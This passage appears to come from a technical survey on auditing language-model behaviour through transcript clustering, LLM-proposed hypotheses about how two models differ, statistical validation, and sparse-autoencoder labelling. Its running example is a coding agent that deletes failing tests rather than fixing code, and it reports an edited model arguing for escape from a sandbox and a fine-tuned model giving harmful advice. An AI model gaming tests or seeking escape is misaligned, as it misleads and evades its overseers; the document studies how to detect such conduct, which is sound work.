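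| Session | Project | What the agent did | Embedding of the raw text | Embedding of a description of conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Payroll | Repaired the code | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| B | Payroll | Deleted the test | (0, 2) | (0, 10) |
| C | Weather | Repaired the code | (10, 0) | (2, 0) |
| D | Weather | Deleted the test | (10, 2) | (2, 10) |

With two clusters, grouping the raw texts by project gives a total squared distance of 4, and grouping them by conduct gives 100. K-means therefore favours putting A with B and C with D, which leaves one deletion in each cluster. If a language model first writes a sentence about each session, such as "The agent deleted a failing test instead of repairing the code", little information about the project remains and the totals reverse. K-means then groups the two deletions, B and D, together.

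K-means can also stop at a worse grouping, one with a higher total. If the centres for the raw texts start at (5, 0) and (5, 2), each session is already closest to the centre of its conduct group, so the centres don't move and the total stays at 100. This would help the investigator here, but in general it makes results depend on the starting positions. Researchers usually run k-means from many starting positions and keep the grouping with the lowest total.

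*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) clustered ten-round stretches of very long conversations between language models, with three separate runs for each of five model families. It used 30 starts for each number of clusters (*k*) from 2 to 10. The clusters mostly separated one run from another. They hardly matched the stages of a conversation, with agreement scores between −0.006 and 0.138 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. So even when the model is the same, clusters can mostly reflect the course each conversation took.

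An investigator can reduce the problem by choosing what to embed. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised models, embedded each conversation in five ways: the first user message, the first assistant message, all the user's messages, all the assistant's messages, and the whole exchange. Embedding only the assistant's messages removes the user's words, but those messages are usually still about the user's subject. Long transcripts can also exceed an embedding model's input limit. The two embedding models in *PRISM-X* accept up to 256 and 8,191 tokens, and a coding agent may delete a test long after either limit.

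Summaries get around the length limit but can omit how the model behaved. *Urania* (2025), which adds formal privacy guarantees to a pipeline like Clio's, embeds a one-sentence summary of at most twenty words. If a model deleted a test during a long bug fix, a summary that short would probably mention the bug but not the deletion, unless the summarizer's instructions covered such actions.

In *Goal-Driven Explainable Clustering via Language Descriptions*, Wang, Shang and Zhong (2023) let the user specify the basis for clustering, such as "why the annotators think the summary is imperfect". A language model proposes clusters to match that request, and a classifier checks which texts fit each one. An optimisation step then picks a set of clusters that covers most of the texts with little overlap.

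In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) at OpenAI used LLM judges to diagnose misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations and then clustered the diagnoses. The judges looked for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and considered whether the model had done something wrong to cause it. The model was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's published rules in these conversations as in others. One diagnosis concerned a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows after an ambiguous request. Another concerned a model that ended eight consecutive messages with the same offer of further help. The clusters reproduced known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

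Because these clusters contain descriptions of conduct, topic matters much less. The drawback is that the method first selects transcripts in which the user becomes upset. It may therefore miss flattery that the user enjoys, and it misses coding agents that work unattended because they have no user who could react.

### Small groups and the choice of *k*

K-means tends to miss rare behaviour even when the embeddings represent it well. Suppose the agent completes 1,000 sessions, half on each project, and deletes a test in ten of them, five per project. Suppose also that the two projects are 4 apart in the embedding space and the deletions are 10 away from everything else. Splitting the sessions by project leaves a total squared distance of 990, while separating out the deletions leaves 4,000. K-means minimises this total, so with two clusters it splits by project, even though the deletions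 are much further away. A third cluster would catch the deletions in this example, but a real corpus has thousands of topics, and using an extra cluster to separate topics may reduce the total more than using it to isolate a rare behaviour.

To protect privacy, Clio also discards clusters with too few conversations or users, though Anthropic's safety staff can switch this off. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. They also keep their values of *k* secret, because an attacker could use them to work out how much coordinated abuse would stay within a larger cluster instead of forming its own.

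No number of clusters, *k*, is correct in general. If *k* is too low, distinct behaviours end up in the same cluster, and if it is too high, a single behaviour is split across several. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (2025) deliberately sets *k* too high, then uses a language model to choose which clusters to merge. The model compares ten summaries from each of two clusters with ten from elsewhere. This replaces the choice of *k* with many judgements about whether two clusters are the same, and those judgements still depend on what the investigator wants to distinguish.

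### Values in Claude's conversations

Clio's early results mostly concerned users. For example, it revealed a network of accounts generating spam for search engines, although none of their conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own. An investigator can study the model instead by changing the question in the first step.

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) started with 700,000 Claude conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer called for more than facts. Claude listed the values the assistant had shown in each, where a value meant any consideration about what is good or right that appeared to influence the response. This produced 3,307 distinct labels, such as "transparency" and "filial piety". The researchers embedded the labels, not the conversations, and used k-means to arrange them into 266 groups, then 26, then 5.

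A few labels were very common. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, "professionalism" in 22.9% and "transparency" in 17.4%. Three-quarters of the labels each appeared in less than 0.04% of conversations. Anthropic used some of these rare labels, such as "dominance" and "amorality", to find conversations in which users may have got around Claude's safety training. Rare conduct was easier to find here because it had its own label before the clustering began.

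To see which values went with which tasks, Huang and colleagues compared the number of times a pair occurred together, *O*, with the number expected if the two were unrelated, *E*:

$$r=\frac{O-E}{\sqrt{E\,(1-p_{\text{value}})(1-p_{\text{task}})}}$$

where each *p* is the share of all the cases that involve that value or that task. Suppose that, of 10,000 mentions of values, 500 come from relationship advice and 200 are of "healthy boundaries". Chance alone would give 10 mentions in both groups. If there are 60, *r* is about 16. Huang and colleagues required at least 4.33, a high bar that allows for the large number of pairs they tested. "Healthy boundaries" was strongly associated with relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" reached 24.55 for discussions of controversial historical events.

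These associations describe what Claude did across different tasks, but they are weak evidence of goals. The labelling prompt counted a value if Claude helped a user achieve it, so helping someone write a polished cover letter could count as "professionalism". In about 20% of the conversations where Claude supported a user's stated values, Claude and the user were labelled with the same value. An assistant trained to go along with any reasonable request could produce much of this pattern without having any preference of its own.

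The conversations in which Claude strongly resisted the user, 3.0% of the total, are more informative. A model that simply agreed with users would have responded differently, and Claude expressed the same value as the user in only 1.2% of these conversations. Claude tended to answer "rule-breaking" and "moral nihilism" with ethical objections, and to state its values openly. But those objections could come from a model that cares about preventing harm or from one that has learned to refuse certain kinds of request. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that conversations alone cannot fully determine a model's underlying values.

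### How the question shapes the clusters

Anthropic has also used Clio to study what people discuss when they ask Claude for advice or support. Its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) draws on a privacy-preserving system that samples conversations daily. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), researchers clustered conversation summaries to help define ways an AI could distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They then wrote a separate scheme for classifying individual conversations.

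In 2026 Anthropic let outside groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR design studies with the tool, which it now calls Anthropic Insights (*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026). Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations but never saw the conversations themselves. The Oxford group found, for instance, that users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm, and to push back when it refused or disagreed. The groups first tested their questions on a public dataset, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's real traffic.

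Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains how this can happen. If a question is worded as if every conversation contains a criticism of Claude, the describing model will find one in every conversation, however small. In the appendix's example, Claude is asked for each user's attitude to running, and might decide that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running because reading is done sitting down. Anthropic removed one set of clusters from the Oxford results because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had made them misleading.

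The naming step can make this worse. Clio's prompts slightly favour names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, since its builders wanted to catch abuse. According to the appendix, agreement with a user may be named "uncritical sycophancy" and a correct answer without hedging may be named "overconfidence". An investigator who reads only the names could conclude that a model has a serious problem when most of the conversations in those clusters are ordinary.

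Clio's published accuracy figures are only slightly reassuring on this point because they concern topics. Tamkin and colleagues did not validate Clio's answers to questions that require judging the model's behaviour. Human reviewers agreed with 98.8% of Huang and colleagues' labels, which shows that the labels fit the conversations but not that the values caused the responses.

Cluster sizes need similar caution. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Each conversation also goes into only one cluster, although about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. Anthropic recommends using classifiers with fixed categories to measure how common something is, and clusters to see what each category contains. It also advises researchers to allow "nothing notable" as an answer.

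### Clustering features instead of transcripts

Giving each transcript many short descriptions lets it belong to several groups. *LLM-Driven Feature Discovery* describes a short exploratory project that did this on 100,000 chats with Google's Gemini models. The researchers split each transcript into the user's turns, the model's written reasoning and its responses. A language model listed 10 to 20 notable features of each part, such as "uses bullet points" or "backtracks in reasoning". The researchers embedded these features and clustered them separately for the three kinds of text, which produced 20,000 clusters in total. A language model named each cluster after reading 100 of its features, and the researchers treated the clusters as the final features.

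Another language model rated how interesting each cluster would be to a safety researcher. Many of the clusters it rated as interesting came from Gemini's thoughts. In some of these, Gemini kept track of how many tokens it could still write, considered whether a situation was real or a role-play, or got stuck in a loop. Clusters with middling and low ratings also showed coherent behaviour, which suggests that the method was producing meaningful groups.

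The researchers then tried to predict Gemini's behaviour. They took the 1,000 most common thought and response features, and trained a simple statistical model, logistic regression, to predict each one from the features of the user's turns. This amounts to a search for tendencies, and for the most part it failed. The five response features with the highest F1 scores were fairly obvious:

| Response feature | F1 | Strongest predictor in the user's turns |
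|---|---|---|
| HTTP status codes and errors | 0.89 | Dependence on external resources and sources |
| Portuguese language | 0.85 | Portuguese phrases and quotes |
| Three-dimensional coordinates | 0.84 | Requests for voxel art (models built from small cubes) |
| Final answer in a box | 0.80 | Mathematical word problems |
| Korean language and script | 0.78 | Use of Korean |

Thoughts were harder to predict. The best F1 score was 0.78, for estimating someone's age, and the fifth best was only 0.53. The researchers note that a high F1 is hard to reach here because a rare feature is absent from nearly every transcript, so even a small rate of false alarms lowers the score a lot.

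Gemini's behaviour may still be predictable despite this failure. The labelling prompt called for interesting features, ideally a few distinct ones rather than many, so a feature could be present in a response and missing from its list. No predictor can do well when the labels are inconsistent in this way. Logistic regression also adds up the influence of separate features, so it would miss a behaviour that depends on a particular combination of them.

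Splitting the transcripts also limits the method. The labelling model was given only one piece at a time, which stopped it from copying the user's topic into its description of the response but also stopped it from comparing the response with the user's message. If a user tells a coding agent to leave the tests alone and the agent deletes one, the disobedience can't be detected without reading both.

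The researchers suggest a stricter test of any such method. Someone would use its results to write a long report on how Gemini behaves, and a language model would use that report to predict Gemini's responses to new prompts. The description would be judged by how accurate those predictions are, whereas a list of clusters only has to look plausible.

### Clustering what models say about themselves

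*Mapping LLM attractor states* clusters a model's descriptions of itself to look for *attractors*, patterns that the model's outputs tend to settle into and return to. It gave DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, each of the 1,000 longest conversations from LMSYS, a public collection, followed by a request to "Deeply feel into which part of you which is most alive right now" and express it in words or sounds.

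The author embedded the replies, compressed each embedding to 50 numbers with a method called UMAP, and tried several ways of finding the number of clusters. DBSCAN and three statistical measures all gave five clusters. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all four used the same compressed data and UMAP can exaggerate the gaps between groups.

The clusters also followed the conversations closely. About 20% of the conversations were close to pornographic, and one cluster of replies was "sensual / embodied". Another consisted of replies in languages other than English. Logistic regression using only an embedding of the conversation predicted the reply's cluster with a kappa score of 0.505, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The author sees this as a way to predict which state a prompt will put the model in. DeepSeek-V3 would also be expected to produce this result if it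 simply continued in the style of the preceding text, most or all of which other models had helped to write.

The request presupposes that the model has parts, that one of them is "most alive", and that the model can feel which one. A model trained to be cooperative will answer in those terms whether or not they describe anything inside it. One commenter suggested repeating the experiment with a very different request, such as asking the model to describe its current processing. If the clusters disappeared, that would mean they came from the combination of conversation and question, not from the model.

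*Models have some pretty funny attractor states* reports what happened when models talked for 30 turns from five open-ended prompts, such as an invitation to discuss anything at all. None of the prompts asked about feelings. One conversation moved from concrete topics to what the researchers call "techno-spiritual jazz", and then to a farewell that never ended. Each model's pattern was roughly the same for all five prompts, so the exact wording did not produce it. But all five prompts gave the model complete freedom, which a user who needs a failing test fixed seldom does.

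## Generating and testing hypotheses about how two models differ

A description of a model's behaviour is easier to test when there is a second model for comparison. The second model may be an earlier checkpoint, a fine-tuned copy or a competitor's product. An investigator can give both models the same prompts, have a language model describe how the answers differ, and check whether the description helps identify which model wrote a new answer. Using the same prompts also removes much of the trouble that subject matter causes in clustering, because both sets of answers cover the same topics.

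### Putting a difference into words

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, divided this work between a *proposer* and a *verifier*. (The first author, Ruiqi Zhong, also co-wrote the paper on goal-driven clustering, but not *ImpossibleBench*.) The proposer, GPT-3, read five texts from each of two groups and completed a sentence about how the second group differed from the first. It did this until it had produced 60 candidate descriptions. The verifier then tested each one on 400 random pairs of texts, one from each group. The score of a description *h* is its *classification accuracy*:

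$$CA(h) = P(x_1 \text{ fits } h \text{ better than } x_0)$$

where *x*<sub>0</sub> is a random text from the first group and *x*<sub>1</sub> a random text from the second. A useless description scores about 0.5. The proposer sees only ten texts at a time and can easily mistake a coincidence for a pattern, so the verifier's larger sample matters a good deal.

The researchers tested the system on 54 datasets that people had already described. For 76% of them, the best version's top five descriptions included one close to the human description, compared with 7% for a smaller GPT-3 with no extra training and no verifier. On another seven datasets, the best version found only a description that correlates with the right one, just as texts about people needing shelter are often about earthquakes. Such a description can still score well. In one case, the system improved on the accepted description.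 Several research teams had used a dataset to test whether models can tell subjective from objective sentences. The system described the subjective group as quotes from film reviews and the objective group as film plot summaries, which is how the dataset's creators had collected them.

A description invented to fit a set of texts will tend to fit that set, so it needs to be tested on other texts. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) split each corpus in half and used one half to find differences and the other to check them. They also let the user state what kind of difference to look for. Their measure of *validity* is the share of texts in one corpus that fit the description minus the share in the other. For example, reviews of Air Canada's low-cost subsidiary mentioned a lack of legroom more often than reviews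 of Air Canada itself. A language model put the validity of this difference at 0.38 on the first half of the data, but human raters put it at 0.16 on the second half. The human figure was also lower for the other four discoveries that the paper describes in detail. Either the model judged more generously than the human raters, or the descriptions partly fitted chance features of the first half.

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Report Cards*, had a language model summarise each model's strengths and weaknesses in a subject. Another model, the guesser, matched two summaries to two sets of answers. The researchers noticed that a summary of a model's mathematical ability could pass this test by mentioning the model's verbal habits, even if its description of the mathematics was wrong. When they paraphrased the answers to remove such habits, the guesser did better with the summaries than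 with a few sample answers from each model. With the original wording, it had done better with sample answers than with summaries on two sets of AI safety questions (90% against 74%, and 95% against 80%), probably in part because the models used stock phrases.

Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, compared pairs of answers to the same prompt. GPT-4o proposed scales on which the answers differed, such as "formal to friendly", which the researchers call vibes. Two judge models then decided which answer in each pair was further along the scale, looking at every pair twice with the order swapped. The *separability score* of a vibe *v* is its average over all *n* pairs:

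$$\text{sep}(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i, \qquad v_i \in \{-1, 0, 1\}$$

If the first model is friendlier in 60 pairs out of 100, less friendly in 20 and tied in 20, the score is 0.4. VibeCheck discards scales that score below 0.05 or on which the judges barely agree, then looks for new scales in the pairs it still gets wrong. In a comparison with rival models, its scales identified Llama-3-70B's answers with 80% accuracy.

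In an earlier study, 200 people looked for differences between GPT-3.5's answers and human ones. VibeCheck found most of the same differences, but not that GPT-3.5 sometimes makes up facts. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that the proposer, GPT-4o, missed it because it belongs to the same family and has related weaknesses. A proposer is therefore likely to overlook faults that it shares with the model under study.

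Other researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for differences, as the next section describes. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a language-model proposer as its baseline. *So What's the Vibe?* (Dunlap, 2026) presents both approaches as tools for diagnosing model behaviour.

### A pipeline for finding side effects

Developers often alter a model for one purpose and want to know what else has changed. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, built a pipeline for this that adds a proper statistical test. It compares an original model with an altered one in six steps:

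1. An embedding model and k-means sort a large set of prompts, the *prompt bank*, into *contexts*, which are groups of prompts on similar subjects. If the bank already has categories, the pipeline uses those.
2. Both models answer the same prompts with the same sampling settings. The pipeline reserves some of the prompts in each context, along with all the answers to them, for testing.
3. GPT-5 reads about 20 pairs of answers from one context and writes a hypothesis of up to 100 words about how the two models differ. Its instructions favour differences in content over differences in style.
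4. A cheaper model, the *discriminator*, reads the hypothesis and one reserved answer, with nothing to show which model wrote it. It rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer matches the original model as the hypothesis describes it. It does this for between 80 and 400 answers, half from each model.
5. A statistical test checks whether the ratings separate the two models, and a correction allows for the number of hypotheses tested.
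6. GPT-5 groups the surviving hypotheses into themes.

The whole process costs about nine cents per hypothesis. GPT-5 also periodically receives a summary of the differences it has already found and an instruction to look for others. Without this step, most of the comparisons produced slightly more validated hypotheses, but the hypotheses overlapped more. The number of validated hypotheses is therefore a poor measure of how many separate things have changed.

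### From ratings to a p-value

The pipeline measures how well a hypothesis distinguishes the two models by its *AUC*, short for "area under the curve". This is the probability that a randomly chosen answer from the original model gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen answer from the altered one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 1 means the ratings separate the models perfectly, and 0.5 means they do no better than chance.

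Suppose the discriminator rates three of the original model's answers at 80, 60 and 40, and three of the altered model's at 70, 30 and 20. There are nine ways to pair an answer from each model, and the original model's answer has the higher rating in seven. The AUC is therefore 7/9, or about 0.78.

The number of pairs won, here 7, is the *Mann–Whitney U* statistic. The Mann–Whitney test uses it to calculate a *p-value*, the probability of getting a U at least this high if the hypothesis were useless and the ratings fell in random order. Six different ratings can be split between two models, three each, in 20 equally likely ways, and four of these give a U of 7 or more. The p-value is therefore 0.2, so an AUC of 0.78 from six answers is very weak evidence.

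Larger samples make the same AUC much more convincing. With *m* answers from one model and *n* from the other, a useless hypothesis has an AUC that varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12mn}}$$

With 60 answers from each model, the standard deviation of the AUC is about 0.053. An AUC of 0.74 would then be about 4.5 standard deviations above 0.5, which would happen by chance alone roughly three times in a million.

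The test assumes that the answers are independent. Pope and colleagues had only 817 questions in one of their prompt banks and drew 20 to 100 answers to each, so several of the reserved answers may be to the same question. The p-values from that bank are therefore less reliable than the others.

### Controlling false discoveries

An investigator who tests 135 useless hypotheses and accepts every p-value below 0.05 will accept about seven of them. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* limits this problem by controlling the *false discovery rate*, the average share of accepted hypotheses that are false alarms. The investigator chooses a target rate, *q*, and sorts the *M* p-values from smallest to largest. The limit for the p-value in position *i* is

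$$\frac{i}{M}\,q$$

Here are five made-up p-values with a target of 5%:

| Position | p-value | Limit | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.02 | No |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 | No |

The procedure finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, here the third, and accepts it along with every smaller one. It therefore accepts 0.022, even though that value exceeds its own limit. It does this because five useless hypotheses would produce an average of 5 × 0.027 = 0.135 p-values of 0.027 or less. The investigator has found three, so the estimated share of false alarms is 0.135/3, or 4.5%. Accepting the fourth would raise the estimate to 5.6%. Without correction, the investigator would have accepted four of the five. The stricter *Bonferroni correction*, which compares every p-value with 0.05/5, would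 have accepted only the first.

The limit loosens as more hypotheses pass. In one of the experiments by Pope and colleagues, 108 of 135 hypotheses passed, with 120 ratings for each. The 108th needed a p-value of no more than 0.04, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.593. If only one hypothesis had passed, it would have needed an AUC of about 0.68. A weak hypothesis can therefore pass because many stronger ones did. At a target of 5%, an investigator should expect up to about five false alarms among the 108, with no indication of which ones they are.

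### Recovering planted personas

Pope and colleagues tested whether the pipeline could find a real difference by planting one. They compared two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of which they told to answer like a particular kind of person, such as someone interested in acquiring power. They tried 36 of these personas, with four runs for each. The prompts asked whether the model would say various statements, grouped by trait. The researchers left out the group that matched the persona, so the pipeline had to identify the persona from responses to the other 35 groups. In one example, the persona was a believer in Hinduism and the prompt was about same-sex attraction. The unaltered copy answered as a neutral AI, while the other discussed the Vedas and dharma.

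On average, 34.6 of the 35 hypotheses passed the test, with a mean AUC of 0.94. The researchers also tested each hypothesis on answers from the other contexts, which gave a *cross-context AUC* of 0.88. A separate language model judged whether each hypothesis described the planted persona. In every run, it judged that at least one did, and on average the pipeline recovered the persona in 65% of contexts.

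The 65% is more informative than the perfect record across runs, because with 35 attempts per run, a judge that wrongly accepted only 5% of non-matching hypotheses would find at least one "match" in 83% of runs. The judge here was about as reliable as a person. On a sample of 60 hypotheses, it agreed with two human raters 83% and 77% of the time, and they agreed with each other 77% of the time. But opposition to LGBTQ rights was recovered in only 10% of contexts, a rate low enough that judging errors could account for a good part of it. Pope and colleagues think the model was reluctant to play that role at all.

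The hypotheses that did not describe the persona still had a mean AUC of 0.90. The researchers found that these usually described related but less specific traits. So a hypothesis can separate two models well without describing what the researchers changed.

Personas planted by prompt are an easy test because the instruction applies to every answer and the researchers chose personas that show up clearly in open-ended text. Many of the personas are also closely related to other contexts. For instance, prompts about wanting popularity are well suited to revealing a persona that wants a large following. The instruction also told the model to speak as if the opinions were its own, so even a vague persona would remove phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". The absence of those phrases could be enough for the discriminator to tell the two copies apart.

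### Three altered models

Pope and colleagues then tried the pipeline on three real alterations:

- *Reasoning distillation* trains a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one. The researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version that had learned from DeepSeek-R1.
- *Knowledge editing* changes a model's weights to replace particular facts. They made ten edits to Llama 3 8B.
- *Unlearning* tries to make a model forget something. They compared Llama 2 7B with a version that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter.

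The prompts came from three banks. Persona contains statements about 135 traits, BOLD contains the openings of Wikipedia sentences, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. The table gives the average number of validated hypotheses over three runs.

| Alteration | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
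| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 | 0.67 |

These counts are not directly comparable across the alterations, because the discriminator rated 120 answers per hypothesis for distillation, 200 for editing and 400 for unlearning. More ratings make a small difference easier to detect, which may partly explain why editing produced more validated hypotheses than distillation on BOLD. The low counts for unlearning are more convincing because that comparison had the most sensitive test.

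The count also depends on the choice of discriminator. In a separate set of runs, the average count per prompt bank for knowledge editing was 29.3 with the usual discriminator, a Qwen model, but 14 with a Gemini model and 16.7 with GPT-5 nano. With all three discriminators, distillation showed the largest effect and unlearning the smallest.

**Distillation.** As expected, the distilled model reasoned step by step. It also stayed on topic, described itself as an AI without personal goals, and rejected harm and deception more consistently. Pope and colleagues suggest that it acquired these behaviors from DeepSeek's model, whose own training had included human feedback. Some of them may have a simpler explanation. The original Llama often drifted into anecdotes and quizzes, as models do when trained to continue text but not to hold a conversation. Any training on helpful answers might have made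 it more focused and less likely to present itself as a person.

The comparison also revealed changes that a yes-or-no questionnaire missed. The distilled model was only about four percentage points more likely than the original to agree with narcissistic statements. But the distilled model analysed the statements, while the original bluntly endorsed or rejected them, and a hypothesis about this difference had an AUC of 0.90.

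The most surprising result came from the model with ten edited facts. One edit made the model say that a man named Abel Seyler had died in Tirana, Albania, and another that Mohammad Naseem had died in Tajikistan. The edited model tended to bring up the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, whatever the prompt was about. When it completed sentences about film and television actors, it often described them as exiles, political prisoners or victims of assassination. The hypothesis describing this had an AUC of 0.877 in its own context but only 0.555 in others, as one would expect because it was specific to actors.

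Pope and colleagues attribute the drift to the edits, and the choice of countries makes this plausible, but they did not test it. A direct test would be to make the same edits with Lima in place of Tirana and see whether the Albanian material disappears.

The edited model also turned open questions into psychological assessments with numbered scales, and appeared more willing to justify harm or deception. An auditor would worry most about this last change, but the evidence for it is among the weakest. For example, one hypothesis was that the edited model described a *sandbox*, a restricted environment for testing an AI, as a prison and more often argued for escape. This hypothesis had an AUC of 0.584 on prompts about sandboxes and 0.492, no better than guessing, on other prompts. A model that brings up political prisoners on all sorts of subjects might well talk about prison and freedom when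 asked about sandboxes without having a goal of escaping.

Making the model unlearn Harry Potter had no detectable effect on its answers about traits and values. In the sentence completions, the altered model more often left blanks, gave vague answers or got facts wrong, but these differences were small, with a maximum AUC of 0.644. None of the hypotheses from this bank mentioned Harry Potter. An auditor who did not already know about the unlearning would have learned that the model had become slightly worse at completing factual sentences, but not what its developers had tried to remove.

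### What "validated" means

A hypothesis is validated when its text helps a particular discriminator tell two models apart on a particular set of prompts. Pope and colleagues state that a validated hypothesis may still contain false clauses and may not be a causal explanation of the difference.

The hypotheses often combine several claims. One of the strongest, with an AUC of 0.919, includes the claims that the original Llama tells irrelevant stories, contradicts itself and sometimes endorses harm, while the distilled model reasons step by step and states its limits as an AI. The discriminator might distinguish the models very well using step-by-step reasoning alone. The high AUC would then be no evidence that the original model endorses harm, although a reader would naturally take the whole hypothesis as confirmed.

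Scoring hypotheses by how well they separate models predictably leads to bundling, because each extra clue can raise the score. The 2022 system of Zhong and colleagues prevented this by cutting off each description at the first comma or full stop, so the verifier had only one claim to check. Pope and colleagues allow up to 100 words and rely on the final summary to sort the claims into themes. These themes are the easiest part of the output to read, but Pope and colleagues leave testing them statistically to future work.

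They did retest short versions of some hypotheses, which they had condensed by hand. The AUC of the one about narcissism fell from 0.900 to 0.746, which suggests that details missing from the short version had contributed to the original score. The AUC of another, about LGBTQ rights, rose slightly from 0.731 to 0.753. When a hypothesis combines several claims, an auditor can check one of them more systematically by writing it as a separate hypothesis and testing it on new answers. Paraphrasing the answers first, as Yang and colleagues did, would show whether the result depends on style.

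Even a true claim may describe only a symptom of the real difference. In the 2023 study, Zhong and colleagues found that women mentioned children or family more often than men did when describing happy moments, but they warn that women might simply mention people of all kinds more often. An investigator comparing two language models can also change the prompts or the training and see whether the difference remains.

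Comparing two models also hides anything they have in common. If an agent deletes failing tests in half the cases where it could, and its predecessor did so equally often, no hypothesis about deletion will distinguish them. The method therefore misses tendencies that have not changed, even dangerous ones. Comparing the agent with an unrelated model might reveal the tendency to delete tests, but it would also show many other differences to sort through.

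### Rare and hidden differences

Kempf and colleagues ran a harder test, because they compared ordinary models with copies that had learned a behaviour through fine-tuning. Their language-model method lists the differences between the models' answers to each prompt, clusters them and summarises each cluster as a hypothesis. They then score each hypothesis on 500 new prompts by *frequency*, which is how often the behaviour appears, and *accuracy*, which is how often the hypothesis identifies the right model when the behaviour does appear.

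One of the models had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice, which can cause emergent misalignment. The method produced the correct hypothesis that the model gave unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. This hypothesis had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of 500 prompts).

A single score can easily hide a result like this. With the same verdicts, the separability score would be 0.034, and Dunlap and colleagues would discard the hypothesis because their cut-off is 0.05. The AUC would be about 0.517 if the discriminator recognised every harmful answer and guessed on the rest. With 400 ratings, a useless hypothesis could easily score that high by chance. Sorting prompts into contexts can help, because if most of the financial questions fall into one context, harmful advice may be common enough there to detect.

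Another model had learned to assume, without saying so, that the user was female. The method missed this and instead reported that the altered model gave shorter, less detailed answers and sometimes repeated itself or broke off. Those differences were real, but they were side effects of the fine-tuning. Kempf and colleagues found that none of the answers they had collected put the assumption into words. Their prompts came from ordinary chatbot conversations, and few gave the model a reason to mention the user's gender. Even on those few, the behaviour was rare and inconsistent.

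An investigator with access to token probabilities may be able to detect such a change sooner. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores two models give to each possible next token, and finds that this comparison can reveal the effects of fine-tuning even on text unrelated to the behaviour. If only outputs are available, the main remedy is to choose better prompts. Kempf and colleagues suggest selecting them to suit the behaviour of interest, and Pope and colleagues suggest an adaptive bank, which adds prompts in areas where the models seem to differ.

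The prompts would need major changes to reveal whether a coding agent deletes tests, because none of the three banks contains a software project with a failing test. Pope and colleagues also collected answers of at most 112 tokens, and their discriminator read them one at a time, whereas an agent may work for hours before it deletes anything. A suitable bank would consist of whole tasks, some with faulty tests and some with accurate ones, and the discriminator would have to read the transcripts or reliable summaries of them. Each task would take far more compute than a short answer, so the investigator could run fewer of them and would detect only a large difference between the agents.

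## Labelling outputs with the features of a second model

An investigator can label every answer once with thousands of concepts and then count the labels. To do this, the investigator passes the finished text through a separate *reader* model and uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to turn the reader's activations into labels. By contrast, a language model that proposes hypotheses can process only a few answers at a time and has to process them again for every new comparison.

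The activations come from the reader model, so the method is still black-box with respect to the model under study and would work even on text written by a person. The labels describe the text as the reader model processes it, and they are not evidence of which concepts the studied model used when writing it. Even a feature found in the studied model's own activations would not settle that question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that finding such a feature does not establish that the model uses it.

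### How a reader labels a text

As the reader processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers, **x**. A single number in this list may respond to many unrelated things. The SAE converts **x** into a much longer list, **a**, in which most entries are zero:

$$\mathbf{a} = \sigma(W_{enc}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{enc})$$

Here *W*<sub>enc</sub> and **b**<sub>enc</sub> are numbers that the SAE learns, and σ is a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Each entry in **a** is the strength of one feature. A second step tries to reconstruct the original activations from the features:

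$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{dec}\,\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

Training makes the reconstruction as accurate as possible while keeping the features sparse. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a common form of the quantity that training minimises:

$$\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert \mathbf{a}\rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, weighted by λ. This penalty pushes the SAE to represent each token with a few features, many of which match something a person can recognise, such as mentions of dogs.

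*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3.3 70B as the reader model, with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) of 65,536 features that the company Goodfire had trained on one of Llama's layers. A language model named each feature by comparing ten passages that activate it with ten that don't and describing the difference.

A text has many tokens, so the researchers keep each feature's highest value anywhere in the text:

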